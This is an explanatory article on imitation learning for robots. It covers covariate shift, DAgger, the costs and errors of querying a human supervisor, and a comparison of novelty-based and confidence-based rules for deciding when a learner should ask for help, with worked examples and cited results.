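# Novelty detection and model confidence as signals for asking a human supervisor in imitation learning

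## Why must an imitation learner choose when to ask its supervisor?

Imitation learning methods teach a robot a skill by example. A supervisor, usually a human, performs the task while the robot records what the supervisor does in each situation. A learning algorithm then fits a function that reproduces the behaviour. This is useful because people who know how to do a task often do not know how to program it, as Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) observe in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*.

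Demonstrations never cover every situation, so the robot eventually reaches one in which the learned function gives a bad answer. If a supervisor is available, the robot can ask for help, but if it asked all the time, the supervisor might as well do the task. The robot therefore needs a rule for when to ask, and researchers have proposed two broad kinds. Novelty detection triggers a request when the situation is unlike the demonstrations. Confidence-based rules trigger one when the learned model has low confidence in its output. The two signals often trigger requests in different situations.

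### A car that learns to steer

One of the oldest applications of imitation learning is a car that learns to keep to a road by copying a human driver. In the late 1980s, Carnegie Mellon's ALVINN project fed a 30-by-32-unit camera image into a neural network with five hidden units and used one of its 30 outputs to steer. Osa and colleagues recount that this small network drove a vehicle across North America.

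The *state* is the situation at one moment, which here is the camera image. The *action* is the steering angle. A *policy* is a function from states to actions, so here it maps an image to a steering angle several times a second. The human drives a few laps, and each moment yields one pair, an image and the angle the human chose.

*Behavioural cloning*, the simplest way to use these pairs, treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. The algorithm looks for the policy that best predicts the human's angle from the image. The *surrogate loss* is the difference between the policy's action and the supervisor's action in the same state. It stands in for the designer's actual goal, staying on the road, which the robot may be unable to measure.

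Suppose the car is driving itself and steers slightly too far left. The next image shows the road from slightly left of centre, where the human rarely drove, so the policy has few training examples to draw on and its next steering angle is a bit worse. A few seconds later the car is at the edge of the road, where the human never drove, and the data contain no example of how to get back. *On and Off-Policy Deep Imitation Learning for Robotics* (Laskey, 2018) uses this kind of lane drift to introduce *covariate shift*, a difference between the states seen in training and the states the policy reaches when it acts.

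He splits the car's total error into two parts. The first is the error the policy would make on fresh states from the same source as the training data, which is the usual problem of generalisation. The second is the extra error caused by the change of states. More laps by the same careful driver reduce the first part but may barely reduce the second.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a linear controller to steer a video game kart at fixed speed. The track floats in space, so the kart falls off if the controller makes a bad enough error. A human expert supplied the steering, and one lap gave about 1,000 labelled images. With behavioural cloning, extra expert laps did not reduce the number of falls. The laps were all very similar, and none included a recovery from an error.

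### How fast the errors grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in states that come from the supervisor's own driving, and the drive lasts T steps. If an error had no effect on later states, the car would make about Tε errors. In the worst case, though, one wrong action puts the car somewhere from which it errs at every remaining step. The chance that the first error has happened by step t is at most tε, and summing this over the drive gives roughly T²ε/2. The general bound, for any cost between 0 and 1 per step, is

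J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

where J(π) is the expected total cost of the learned policy π over the drive, and J(π\*) is the supervisor's.

For example, a one-minute drive with five steering decisions a second has T = 300. If ε = 0.001, independent errors would average 0.3 per drive, while the bound on the extra cost is 90. Doubling the length of the drive quadruples this bound.

This is a worst case, and in some problems the cost does grow with T², but later work found conditions under which it grows more slowly. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy according to how little probability it gave to the supervisor's action. They proved that the cost need grow only linearly with T if the supervisor is deterministic, the learner uses the same policy at every time step, and the model class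 can represent the supervisor's policy. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall did not get worse as the task got longer.

For continuous actions such as steering angles, the theory is less encouraging. A learned angle almost never equals the human's exactly, so a bound that counts mismatches is of little use. Simchowitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, constructed problems in which the error grows exponentially with the length of the task, and longer demonstrations do not help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites this result as evidence that changing the learning procedure alone cannot avoid the problem, and that something else must change, such as how one collects the data.

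So error does not always grow with the square of the task's length, and how much drift matters depends on the task. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that behavioural cloning can be unstable in practice and that access to the supervisor during learning can help.

### DAgger: labels for the learner's own mistakes

If the data lack recoveries, one fix is to let the car get into trouble and ask the human what to do there. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell turned this into an algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation):

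1. The supervisor drives some laps, and the algorithm trains a first policy on them.
2. The car drives with that policy, mistakes included, and records every state it visits.
3. The supervisor gives, for each of those states, the action he or she would have taken.
4. The algorithm adds the new pairs to all the earlier data.
5. It trains a new policy on the whole collection, and the cycle goes back to step 2.

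The steps are repeated because each new policy produces a new distribution of states. Retraining changes the steering angle the policy chooses for some images, and a different angle changes the images that follow. If the second policy no longer drifts left on the first straight, the car now reaches a sharp bend that the first policy never got to. The labels from step 3 cover the states that the *previous* policy visited. Standard statistical learning assumes that training and test data come from one fixed distribution, but here training changes the test distribution.

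Under technical conditions on the loss, and after a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one policy in the sequence is guaranteed to have an error on its *own* states close to that of the best single policy for the aggregated data. If ε_N is that best error, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the supervisor drives from then on, the extra cost is about uTε_N. On a road where a good driver can correct any single slip within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows linearly with T. On a cliff edge, u can be as large as T, so the extra cost can again grow quadratically.

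DAgger solved the kart problem. After 5 rounds the kart almost never fell off, and after 15 it did not fall at all.

### What a query costs

A *query* is a request to the supervisor, either for the correct action in a state or to take over control. DAgger makes one for every state the robot visits. On one track in a video game, fifteen rounds of one lap each produce about 15,000 labelled images. Labelling them one by one at two seconds each would take a person more than eight hours.

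The labels may also be poor. In a pilot study for *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) had ten Berkeley students teach a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations by *teleoperation*, driving the arm with a game controller. The researchers then compared two ways of adding 40 more. In one, the student kept teleoperating. In the other, the student watched half-speed video of the robot's own attempts and used a mouse to mark what it should have done, in two DAgger rounds of 20. The researchers tested each policy on 30 new arrangements. Policies trained on teleoperated data succeeded about 60% of the time, and policies trained with retroactive labels about 40%.

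The researchers had two explanations. The first was that people are bad at this sort of labelling. They asked five of the ten participants to teleoperate the arm and then reproduce the same controls through the labelling interface. The teleoperated and labelled controls had a correlation of 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for translation. In Laskey's later account, a person at the controls adjusts continuously to what the robot does, whereas a person labelling a video never sees the effect of the label and may not notice that its size is well off. The study does not report how closely people repeat their own teleoperation, so some of the mismatch may be ordinary human variability.

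The second explanation was that a robot running a bad policy gets into unusual states, where the right action is a complicated recovery that is hard to learn. Consistent with this, the policies trained with retroactive labels had a higher surrogate loss on held-out data (3.4 mm against 2.1 mm in translation).

This early study, with ten people, one task, one interface and only two rounds of DAgger, is too limited to judge the algorithm in general. The same paper also tested DAgger in 100 random grid worlds with a simulated supervisor that never errs. DAgger beat behavioural cloning there when the policy was a simple linear model, and the two tied when it was a deep decision tree. The pilot does cast doubt on the assumption that human labels are always correct and take only a click to obtain.

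One response is to get recoveries into the data without asking for labels. Laskey's DART algorithm adds random disturbances to the supervisor's controls during the demonstration, so the supervisor has to correct for them. When four supervisors taught a Toyota robot to reach a mustard bottle behind other groceries, the better of two noise settings raised the success rate from 49% to 79%. The robot still failed about one time in five after the demonstrations were over, and in those cases somebody has to notice, while the robot acts, that it needs help.

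### Asking selectively

Choosing when to ask is a form of *active learning*, in which the learner chooses which examples a human should label. In the textbook version, called pool-based, the algorithm has all the unlabelled examples at once and picks the most useful. A learner driving a car meets states one at a time and must decide whether to ask about each one before the next arrives. This is *stream-based* active learning, and Laskey frames imitation learning this way, with the stream coming from whatever policy is currently driving. A typical rule computes a score for each state and queries the supervisor when the score crosses a threshold.

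A query can work in two ways, which suit different purposes. In the first, the car flags the state and keeps driving, and the supervisor labels the state afterwards. Nobody has to be on call, and the data cover the states the policy actually reaches. But the label comes too late to prevent a crash, so this method is suited to simulators and test tracks, and it has the problems of retroactive labelling. SHIV, Laskey's novelty-based algorithm, works this way.

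In the second form, the car signals and the human takes the wheel until the danger has passed. This can keep the car on the road, and the human gets feedback from driving while making the correction. However, it requires a supervisor who is ready at any moment. It also changes the data. Once the human has steered the car back to the centre of the lane, the states that follow result from the human's driving, so the data don't show where the policy's error would have led.

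A rule of either form can make two kinds of error. A *missed risky state* is one in which the policy errs although the score indicated that the state was safe (a false negative). A *false alarm* is a query in a state that the policy would have handled correctly. False alarms are easy to recognize because the supervisor's answer agrees with what the policy was about to do. A missed risky state produces no query and hence no label, so it may go unnoticed until the car leaves the road. To count misses properly, an experimenter needs the supervisor's action in every state, including those where the robot did not ask, which is much easier to get when the supervisor is a program.

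Moving the threshold to miss fewer risky states causes more needless queries, and vice versa. If 20 of the 1,000 states in a lap are risky, a rule that catches 90% of them and raises an alarm in 5% of the safe states will catch 18, miss 2, and query the supervisor needlessly 49 times. A more cautious threshold might catch 19 but raise alarms in 15% of the safe states, which makes 147 needless queries. Because risky states are rare, even a decent rule produces mostly false alarms, and each additional risky state it catches adds more of them than the last.

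Laskey saw the same trade-off in a driving simulator. With SHIV's risk setting at its most cautious, the learner asked for 4,122 labels and the final policies averaged 5.8 crashes. At the most permissive setting, it asked for only 521 labels, but the average rose to 13.2 crashes. Changing the threshold only trades label requests against crashes. Reducing both misses and false alarms requires a score that better separates risky states from safe ones, whether it is based on the state's distance to the training data or on the model's own outputs.

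## Why would a novel state be a risky one?

The argument for asking in novel states has four steps:

1. A learning guarantee limits the policy's error only on states from the training distribution.
2. Where the training data are sparse, no demonstration forces the policy to act as the supervisor would.
3. The policy may therefore err there.
4. An error may do harm, and some harm is irreversible.

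Laskey reasons this way when he counts a state as risky if few training states are near it. The argument supports asking the supervisor as a precaution, but it doesn't show that the policy will err in a novel state. If errors there are rare, most queries will be false alarms.

The guarantee also covers only the average error. Suppose a policy errs in 1% of the states encountered when the supervisor drives. If the approach to one sharp bend makes up 0.5% of those states, the policy could be wrong throughout that approach and still have an overall error rate of 1%. The guarantee therefore offers little protection in rare states within the training distribution and none in states outside it.

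Where demonstrations are sparse, a policy can fit all of them and still err. Suppose the human never drove more than 30 cm from the centre of the lane. One policy steers back towards the centre from any offset. Another does the same up to 30 cm but steers off the road beyond that. Both match every demonstration perfectly, so the data give no basis for choosing between them. The choice depends on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, such as a bias towards simpler functions, which may well favour the sensible policy.

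### Three meanings of "within the training distribution"

People use this phrase in at least three senses, and a robot that asks outside the training distribution will behave differently under each.

The *support* of the distribution is, roughly, the set of all states that could have come up in training. A *high-density region* is one where training states are common. Laskey defines this region precisely as a quantile level set, the smallest region that holds a chosen share of the probability, such as 95%. If the share is 100%, the region is the support. By the *closeness* definition, a state is within the distribution if some recorded training state lies within a chosen distance of it.

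Suppose the human's offset from the centre of the lane follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 cm. A bell curve never reaches zero, so every offset is inside the support, even one that would put the car in a ditch. The 95% region extends about 39 cm to each side. Suppose also that the driver once drifted to 80 cm and steered back. An offset of 81 cm is then inside the support, outside the 95% region and 1 cm from a training example. A robot that judges novelty by density would ask for help there, while one that judges it by distance to the nearest training example would drive on, relying on that single example.

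That may be fine if the driver's correction was good. But if the recorded angle was a mistake, there are no other examples nearby to outweigh it. Laskey similarly objects that nearest-neighbour distance treats a handful of outliers as familiar if they lie close to one another, even though they are far from the rest of the data.

A state can also sit in the middle of the distribution with no example near it. Suppose ten numbers describe a state, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the robot has 1,000 examples that divide the space equally, each example has to represent a ten-dimensional cube about half as wide as the whole space. Camera images have far more than ten numbers.

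Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, separates support from density because a robot may be inside the support of its training data but in a region with too little data for reliable behaviour. Agia argues that with large pretrained policies, designers have trouble telling whether a state is inside the support and whether the data around it is dense enough, so a change of scene that looks trivial may cause a failure.

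Support is the least useful of the three meanings for deciding when to ask, because it only excludes states that could never have come up. The average guarantee weights states by how often they occur, so it is an argument about density. Inferring a small error from closeness requires the further assumption that nearby states call for similar actions.

### How far does one example reach?

Let x′ be a training state in which the policy's action differs from the supervisor's by e. Let x be a new state at distance d from x′. Suppose that the policy π changes by at most L₁ per unit of distance and the supervisor's policy π\* by at most L₂. The error at x then has three possible sources: the policy's change between the two states, the error it already had at x′, and the supervisor's change between the two states. By the triangle inequality,

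|π(x) − π\*(x)| ≤ |π(x) − π(x′)| + |π(x′) − π\*(x′)| + |π\*(x′) − π\*(x)| ≤ L₁d + e + L₂d

so the error is at most e + (L₁ + L₂)d.

For the car, distance d is the sideways offset in metres, and error is measured in degrees of steering. If L₁ = 2, L₂ = 3 and e = 1, the error bound is 1 + 5d. If errors of up to 5 degrees are safe, the bound reaches that limit at d = 0.8. A robot that follows this rule drives by itself within 80 cm of the example and asks the supervisor beyond that.

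This is an upper bound on the error. One metre from the example, the bound is 6 degrees, but the true error could be anything from 0 to 6. Past 0.8 m, the error is no longer guaranteed to be within tolerance, though it may still be. The error would grow by the full 5 degrees per metre only if the policy and the human turned the wheel in opposite directions as the car moved away from the example. If both turn it the same way at their maximum rates, the gap between them changes by only 1 degree per metre, and the error stays within tolerance for at least 4 m. A policy that has learned anything about steering will probably turn the wheel the same way as the human. In that case, the robot starts asking for help at 0.8 m when it could have waited until 4 m, five times as far.

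The threshold can also be too generous if the designer underestimates L₂. The designer can estimate L₁ by examining the policy, but L₂ describes the human's behavior and can be estimated only where demonstrations are dense. Suppose the human steers much more sharply near a crash barrier, so that L₂ is 30 there. The bound becomes 1 + 32d, and the example covers only states within 12.5 cm. A robot that still used 80 cm would carry on through states where it has no assurance. Laskey warns that his own novelty measure will mark risky states as safe if the supervisor's policy varies sharply and the measure is set to let each example cover a wide area.

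An obstacle in the middle of the road is a worse case, because the supervisor passes it on whichever side of its centre they are already on. A tiny shift in position across the centre makes their action jump, so no finite L₂ exists and the bound fails however close the nearest example is.

The nearest example doesn't always give the best assurance, either. An example 0.1 m away where the policy's error is 3 degrees gives a bound of 3.5 degrees, while one 0.5 m away with an error of 0.2 degrees gives a bound of 2.7. If the policy is off by 5.5 degrees at a training state, the bound exceeds the tolerance even at distance zero, so a state can lack assurance even when it is in the training data.

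Finally, a tolerance of five degrees may be harmless on a wide road but fatal beside a cliff, so using the same tolerance in every state assumes that the supervisor keeps some safety margin everywhere.

### Bounding the harm directly

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) formalizes this reasoning in a theorem. The theorem bounds how much more dangerous the learner's action is than the supervisor's, rather than how much the two actions differ.

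In their model, a learner receives an input at each step and either acts or queries the supervisor, whom they call a mentor. Each action has a payoff, which is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. A catastrophe is any harm that nobody can repair, such as a crash. The chance of getting through all T steps is the product of the payoffs, so small risks accumulate quickly. For example, a payoff of 0.999 at each of 1,000 steps leaves only a 37% chance of reaching the end. The learner never observes the payoffs, because in reality one finds out whether a crash happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the supervisor's answers.

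The learner's *regret* is the supervisor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. Plaut and his co-authors want the total regret to go to zero as T grows, while the share of steps with a query also goes to zero. The usual goal in online learning, the branch of learning theory where a learner must perform while it learns, is much weaker: only the average regret per step has to go to zero. A driver who crashed 100 times in 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in a million would meet the usual goal.

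In place of the rates L₁ and L₂, they assume *local generalisation*. Suppose the learner, in state x, takes the action that the supervisor would choose in another state x′. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step must then differ from the supervisor's by at most L times the distance between the states:

|μ(x, π\*(x)) − μ(x, π\*(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

where μ(x, a) is the payoff of action a in state x.

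This assumption can hold even where the supervisor's action changes abruptly between neighbouring states. Just left of the obstacle's centre, the human passes on the left, but passing on the right would be about as safe. Using the action from a state just right of centre therefore does no harm, although the two steering angles are far apart.

The algorithm has two parts. The first keeps a weight for every candidate policy, queries the supervisor at random moments and lowers the weights of the policies that would have given the wrong answer. When it doesn't query, it picks a policy at random according to these weights, and that policy proposes an action. The second part then searches the recorded answers for states in which the supervisor chose *that same action*. If the nearest of these is within a set distance of the current state, the learner takes the action, and otherwise it asks the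 supervisor.

The weights limit how often the proposed action is wrong. When it is wrong, the distance check ensures that the supervisor took the same action in a nearby state, so local generalisation caps the added chance of catastrophe at L times the distance threshold. If that cap is 0.001 and the learner makes 50 errors, together they add at most 0.05.

Unlike plain novelty detection, the check depends on the proposed action as well as the state. If the supervisor has always steered left in similar states and the policy proposes to steer right, the learner will ask the supervisor, however familiar the state is.

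### Why closeness alone is not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that local generalisation, which suggests asking when far from earlier answers and acting when close, is not sufficient by itself. For any learner whose share of queries goes to zero, the worst-case regret approaches 1. This means that in some problems the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the supervisor would certainly avoid, even if the learner knows L and the whole sequence of inputs in advance.

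Their proof takes inputs between 0 and 1 and divides this range into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous. The safe action varies between sections without any pattern, so an answer in one section doesn't help in another. With a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 queries and L = 1, at least 9,000 sections never get a query, and the learner guesses wrong in about half of them. Because the sections are so short, each wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000. But the learner makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, and its chance of surviving them all is roughly 1 in 77,000.

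So a small cost per error doesn't help if the errors never stop. Something must also limit their number, and for this the theorem requires that the supervisor's policy belong to a known class simple enough to learn. Two standard measures of simplicity come in here, both for problems with two actions:

- The *VC dimension* of a class is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a policy matching every possible assignment of the two actions. Rules of the form "steer left if the offset exceeds θ" have VC dimension 1.
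- The *Littlestone dimension* is the number of errors that an opponent who chooses the inputs one at a time can force on the best possible learner, when some policy in the class is always right. For the same steering rules it is infinite, since the opponent can keep choosing offsets closer and closer to the unknown θ.

The guarantee holds if the Littlestone dimension is finite. It also holds if the VC dimension is finite and the inputs are not too concentrated, meaning no region is ever more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. A separate argument extends the result to more than two actions.

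Here d is whichever dimension applies, and n is the number of coordinates that describe an input. The expected regret is at most of order (dL/σ) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T, without the factor 1/σ in the Littlestone case. The number of queries grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. With one coordinate, these powers are T^(−1/3) and T^(5/6), so the total regret and the share of steps with a query both go to zero as T grows.

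### When the learner's actions change what comes next

The 2024 model compares the learner and the supervisor on the same sequence of inputs, so it ignores the harm from covariate shift. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to Markov decision processes, where each state depends on the previous state and action. The learner in this setting can make mistakes that it can never undo, isn't reset after a failure, and must earn reward as well as stay safe.

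Regret now compares the total reward the supervisor would earn on its own path with what the learner earns on its path. If the learner ends up in a ditch at step 10 and the supervisor wouldn't have, the reward the learner loses at every later step counts toward its regret. The proof splits this regret into the loss from reaching worse states and the loss from choosing worse actions in the states the learner reaches, much as Laskey splits a policy's error into covariate shift and generalisation.

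The rule is still to follow a default learner in familiar states and ask otherwise. Any learner that does well when errors are harmless can serve as the default, whereas the 2024 proof covered only one algorithm. Total regret and the number of queries now both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). This is slower than T, so the learner's average reward approaches the supervisor's while it asks less and less often.

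How much less often the learner asks depends heavily on n. Ignoring constants, the formula gives about 32,000 queries in a million steps (3%) with one coordinate, and about 900 million queries in a billion steps (90%) with 100 coordinates. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this and say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The number of queries is high partly because their learner starts with no data, and they expect that initial demonstrations would improve the bounds considerably.

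They also assume that the learner can measure its exact distance from the relevant earlier states, which they liken to having a perfect detector of out-of-distribution states. Nobody has such a detector, and their defence of local generalisation makes the requirement more demanding than it first appears. Suppose the risk of cancer jumped as soon as a spot on an X-ray exceeded 3 mm. A 3.0 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot would then be close in size but far apart in danger, which seems to violate local generalisation. They reply that size is the wrong way to describe the spots, and that a better description would place the two far apart. The learner doesn't need to know this description, but its distances must agree with it, so the difficulty moves from the supervisor's behaviour to the novelty measure.

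### Large policies in unfamiliar homes

The theorems establish that a learner can stay safe by asking in unfamiliar states, but not how often it would have erred there without asking. That has to be measured, and large robot policies now provide some evidence.

One of these is π0.5, developed by the robotics company Physical Intelligence. It is a *vision-language-action model*, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. According to *π0.5* (2025), the training data included about 400 hours of mobile robots doing household tasks in about 100 homes, along with data from other kinds of robot and captioned images from the web. The researchers then tested the robots in three real homes that were not in the training data. The tasks were to put dishes in the sink, clothes in a laundry basket and items in a drawer, with ten trials of each task in each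 home. The researchers report that the robots succeeded consistently.

A more informative experiment used mock homes, where the researchers could control the conditions. They trained versions of the model on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, with the same number of distinct samples for each version. Performance generally rose with the number of locations. For comparison, they also trained a version on data from the test homes themselves. The version trained on 104 other locations did about as well, which suggests that being in a new home reduced its performance little, if at all.

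Two further versions left out the rest of the training mixture, which came from other robots and the web. Both did significantly worse, including the one trained on the test homes. A novelty measure based on the mobile-robot data would have rated the test homes as familiar to that policy and novel to the full model, yet the full model did better.

The robot had more trouble with new objects than with new homes. With more training locations, it got better at picking up the object a person named and putting it in the right place, but it improved faster for familiar categories of object than for unfamiliar ones. Leaving the web images out of training made performance significantly worse on unfamiliar categories but barely changed it on familiar ones, where Physical Intelligence reports a success rate of 83% with the images and 82% without. The images contain no robot actions, so the model can't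 have learned from them how to handle an object. They probably helped it recognise the object, and it could then use movements learned from other objects.

A model may still do what the supervisor would in a state with no demonstrations nearby, if other training has taught it which differences to ignore. Sparse demonstrations therefore don't necessarily leave the policy unconstrained.

Novel objects that make one policy fail may have little effect on another. In *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a policy called ACT cleaned a dish in 86% of trials under standard conditions. Its success rate fell to about 12% with unseen dishes in random positions, and to zero on unzipping an unseen bag. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, dropped only from 85% to 81% on the dish task when conditions moved outside its training distribution. If a robot asked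 for help with every new dish, most of its requests would be justified under ACT, but most would be false alarms under π0.

These results concern new rooms and objects in tasks the robot has practised. Performance can be poor when the task itself is new. In *Embodied Interpretability* (2026), π0.5 averaged only 24% success on manipulation tasks that were absent from its training. Among the tasks it had trained on, it always succeeded in taking meat off a grill and closed a jar 87% of the time, but it never succeeded at several others, including fitting a part onto a square peg, placing cups and putting a shape into a shape sorter.

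*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five vision-language-action models and three general-purpose AI agents in 5,699 head-to-head comparisons at 124 sites outside the laboratory, including offices, homes, food courts and factories. The systems had no training for the particular task, and all of them struggled to complete tasks reliably. Some of the tasks may simply have been hard, so this result doesn't show that novelty causes failure. In another part of the study, the researchers gave each policy 100 demonstrations per task, recorded with the same robot at the same site. Even with these demonstrations, no policy completed any of the five tasks on a humanoid robot, and average progress was between 13% and 23%. Measuring the effect of novelty itself requires a comparison like the one with π0.5, where a second model gets data from the test setting.

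More recent models may also generalize to some new tasks. Physical Intelligence claims "first signs" of this ability in π0.7, which it released in April 2026. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that a two-armed industrial robot folded T-shirts with 80% success, although nobody had collected folding data on that robot. The folding data came from other robots, so the movement was new only to this one.

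### What counts as novel for a very broad corpus?

The training distribution is easy to identify for a car that has learned from a few laps. It is harder to identify for π0.5, where it could mean the 400 hours of mobile-robot data, all the robot data, or everything including the web images. A kitchen in a new home is novel relative to the mobile-robot data but quite ordinary relative to the full training set.

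If a state counts as novel whenever its combination of conditions is new, almost every state is novel. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) lists camera position, the wording of the instruction, the starting positions of robot and objects, and table height among the conditions that vary in ordinary use. Six such factors with ten settings each give a million combinations. Even a very large corpus will miss most of these, although it may contain each individual setting many times. A robot that asked for help with every new combination would therefore ask almost constantly.

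Gao, Sadigh and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs*, object to calling a task "unseen" without further detail, since a new kitchen layout demands much more of a policy than a new countertop colour. They compare each test task with the demonstrations in a chosen dataset and sort it into one of three categories:

| Category | What the dataset contains |
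|---|---|
| In-distribution | A demonstration that starts from a matching scene and whose actions would work in the test |
| Visual generalisation | A demonstration whose actions would work, but only from scenes that look different |
| Behavioural generalisation | No demonstration whose actions would work |

An old demonstration of placing a lemon on a plate may still work if someone has put a few extra objects on the table, because the policy only has to ignore them. If the plate has moved, the old movements will miss it. The argument that sparse data leave the policy unconstrained is strongest in the second case, because no recorded movement fits.

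Gao and colleagues apply these categories to large datasets by retrieving the demonstrations most similar to the test and having a vision-language model compare them with it. This method gave the right category 92.5% of the time on one family of tasks, but it did worse where the visual differences were subtle. Because it looks only at the scene before the robot starts moving, it can classify a task but can't determine when the robot should ask for help partway through. Outside users often couldn't apply it, since many of the largest training sets are proprietary.

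The designer of a query rule therefore has to choose which data to measure novelty against. If a company adapts π0 to its own kitchen with a few hundred demonstrations and measures novelty against those, the robot may ask about every new dish, including the many it could handle. If the company measures against the whole pretraining corpus, few scenes will look new, and the robot may go ahead with a task it has no suitable movements for. It would be more useful to test whether the data contain a demonstration whose *actions* would work in the present state. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues does something similar by looking for a nearby state in which the supervisor took the proposed action.

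## What do measures of the model's own confidence miss?

The robot computes measures of the model's own confidence from the outputs of the policy it has already trained, so the designer does not have to choose which data to compare a state with, as measuring novelty requires. Laskey calls these measures *estimator-centric*, the estimator being the trained model. They take little compute, and they come from research on active learning, where they can greatly reduce the number of labels a learner needs. However, they can indicate high confidence in a wrong action when a state is far from the training data. They can also trigger queries that teach the policy nothing when a state is close to that data.

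### How to turn a model's outputs into a score

Suppose the car has only two actions, left and right, and its policy is a linear classifier. From the state x it computes f(x) = w·x + b, where training sets the weights w and b. It steers right if f(x) is positive and left if it is negative. The states where f(x) = 0 form the *decision boundary*, and w, the boundary's *normal*, is perpendicular to it. The distance from a state to the boundary, often called the *margin*, is

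|f(x)| / ‖w‖

The robot queries the supervisor when the current state's distance from the decision boundary is below a threshold. The reasoning is that slightly different training data would have moved the boundary slightly, changing the action only in states close to it.

Many models give a probability for each action instead. For the two-action classifier, a common formula is p(right | x) = 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))). The robot can then use the *highest class probability*, the largest p(a | x) over all actions a, and query when it is low. Or it can query when the *entropy* is high:

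H(x) = −Σₐ p(a | x) log₂ p(a | x)

Entropy is zero when one action has all the probability and largest when all actions are equally likely. With two actions, entropy and the highest action probability rank states by confidence in the same order, but with three they can differ. For example, probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same highest value, but their entropies are 1 and 1.5 bits.

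*Query by committee* uses several models and triggers a query where they disagree. Burbidge, Rowland and King (2007), in *Active Learning for Regression Based on Query by Committee*, trace it to work by Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky in 1992, who drew the members at random from all the models that fit the labelled data. Later versions trained each member on a different part of the data or from different starting weights. With discrete actions, the robot can query whenever two members choose different ones. With steering angles, it can use the variance of their k predictions:

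v(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ (πᵢ(x) − π̄(x))²

where πᵢ(x) is the angle from member i and π̄(x) is the average.

### Confident and wrong

Suppose two numbers describe each state of a car. The training states lie in two tight clusters, one around (−1, 0), where the supervisor steered left, and one around (1, 0), where the supervisor steered right. The vertical line through the origin classifies them all correctly. The car then drifts into states around (4, 3), where the supervisor would steer left.

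| Score | At (1, 0), a training cluster | At (4, 3), the new states |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the boundary | 1 | 4 |
| Highest class probability | 73% | 98% |
| Entropy | 0.84 bits | 0.13 bits |
| Distance to the nearest cluster centre | 0 | 4.24 |

The policy wrongly steers right at (4, 3), yet the first three scores indicate more confidence there than in the middle of the training data. A linear score keeps growing as a state moves away from the boundary, so some of the most confident outputs occur in the most remote states.

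A committee may not help. Three members with normals (1, 0), (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) score the new state 4, 4.6 and 3.4, so they all steer right and don't trigger a query. A novelty measure would trigger one, because the nearest cluster centre is 4.24 away. A single label would then be enough to correct the policy, since a boundary with normal (1, −2), for example, classifies both clusters and the new state (4, 3) correctly.

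That last boundary also fits the original training data, so a committee could have included it. A boundary with normal (1, b) classifies both cluster centres correctly for any b, and it steers left at (4, 3) if b is below −4/3. If the designer drew members at random from all the directions that separate the two centres, each would have about a 20% chance of steering left there. Three members would then disagree about half the time, and ten about 90% of the time. Members trained on overlapping parts of two tight clusters will be much more alike. Disagreement far from the data therefore depends mostly on how the designer makes the members differ.

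The class probability fails for a different reason. Suppose the model fits a two-dimensional bell curve to each cluster, with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, and gets the probability of an action by comparing the two densities:

p(right | x) = p(x | right) / (p(x | right) + p(x | left))

At (4, 3), the density of the right-hand curve is only about 1/8,100 of its peak, which is strong evidence that the state is unusual. The density of the left-hand curve is about 3,000 times lower still, so the probability of steering right is 99.97%. The two low densities show that neither cluster is close, but the division that produces the probability discards this information.

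A novelty rule would trigger a query at (4, 3) whether or not steering right was correct. Nothing in the training data can settle which is the case, and the confidence scores there don't indicate whether the policy is wrong.

### Laskey's stationarity objection

Laskey traces such failures to the assumption that the state distribution is *stationary*, meaning that new states come from the same distribution as the training data. This is usually true in textbook active learning, but DAgger's retraining makes it false. *Active Imitation Learning* similarly points out that standard active learning methods assume access to the distribution of inputs that matter, or to a large sample from it, and that an imitation learner has neither.

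The designer assumes a distribution when interpreting the margin, not when computing it. Suppose the policy errs in only 1% of the held-out demonstration states that are more than 0.5 from the boundary. That average gives no reason to expect a 1% error rate around (4, 3).

A model's confidence becomes unreliable when the car reaches states far from any training data, whether or not its policy has changed. A behaviourally cloned policy stays fixed after training, but it still drifts into states the supervisor never visited. Retraining changes the policy, but if the car only visits the same well-covered states in different proportions, the confidence score in each state can remain a reasonable guide.

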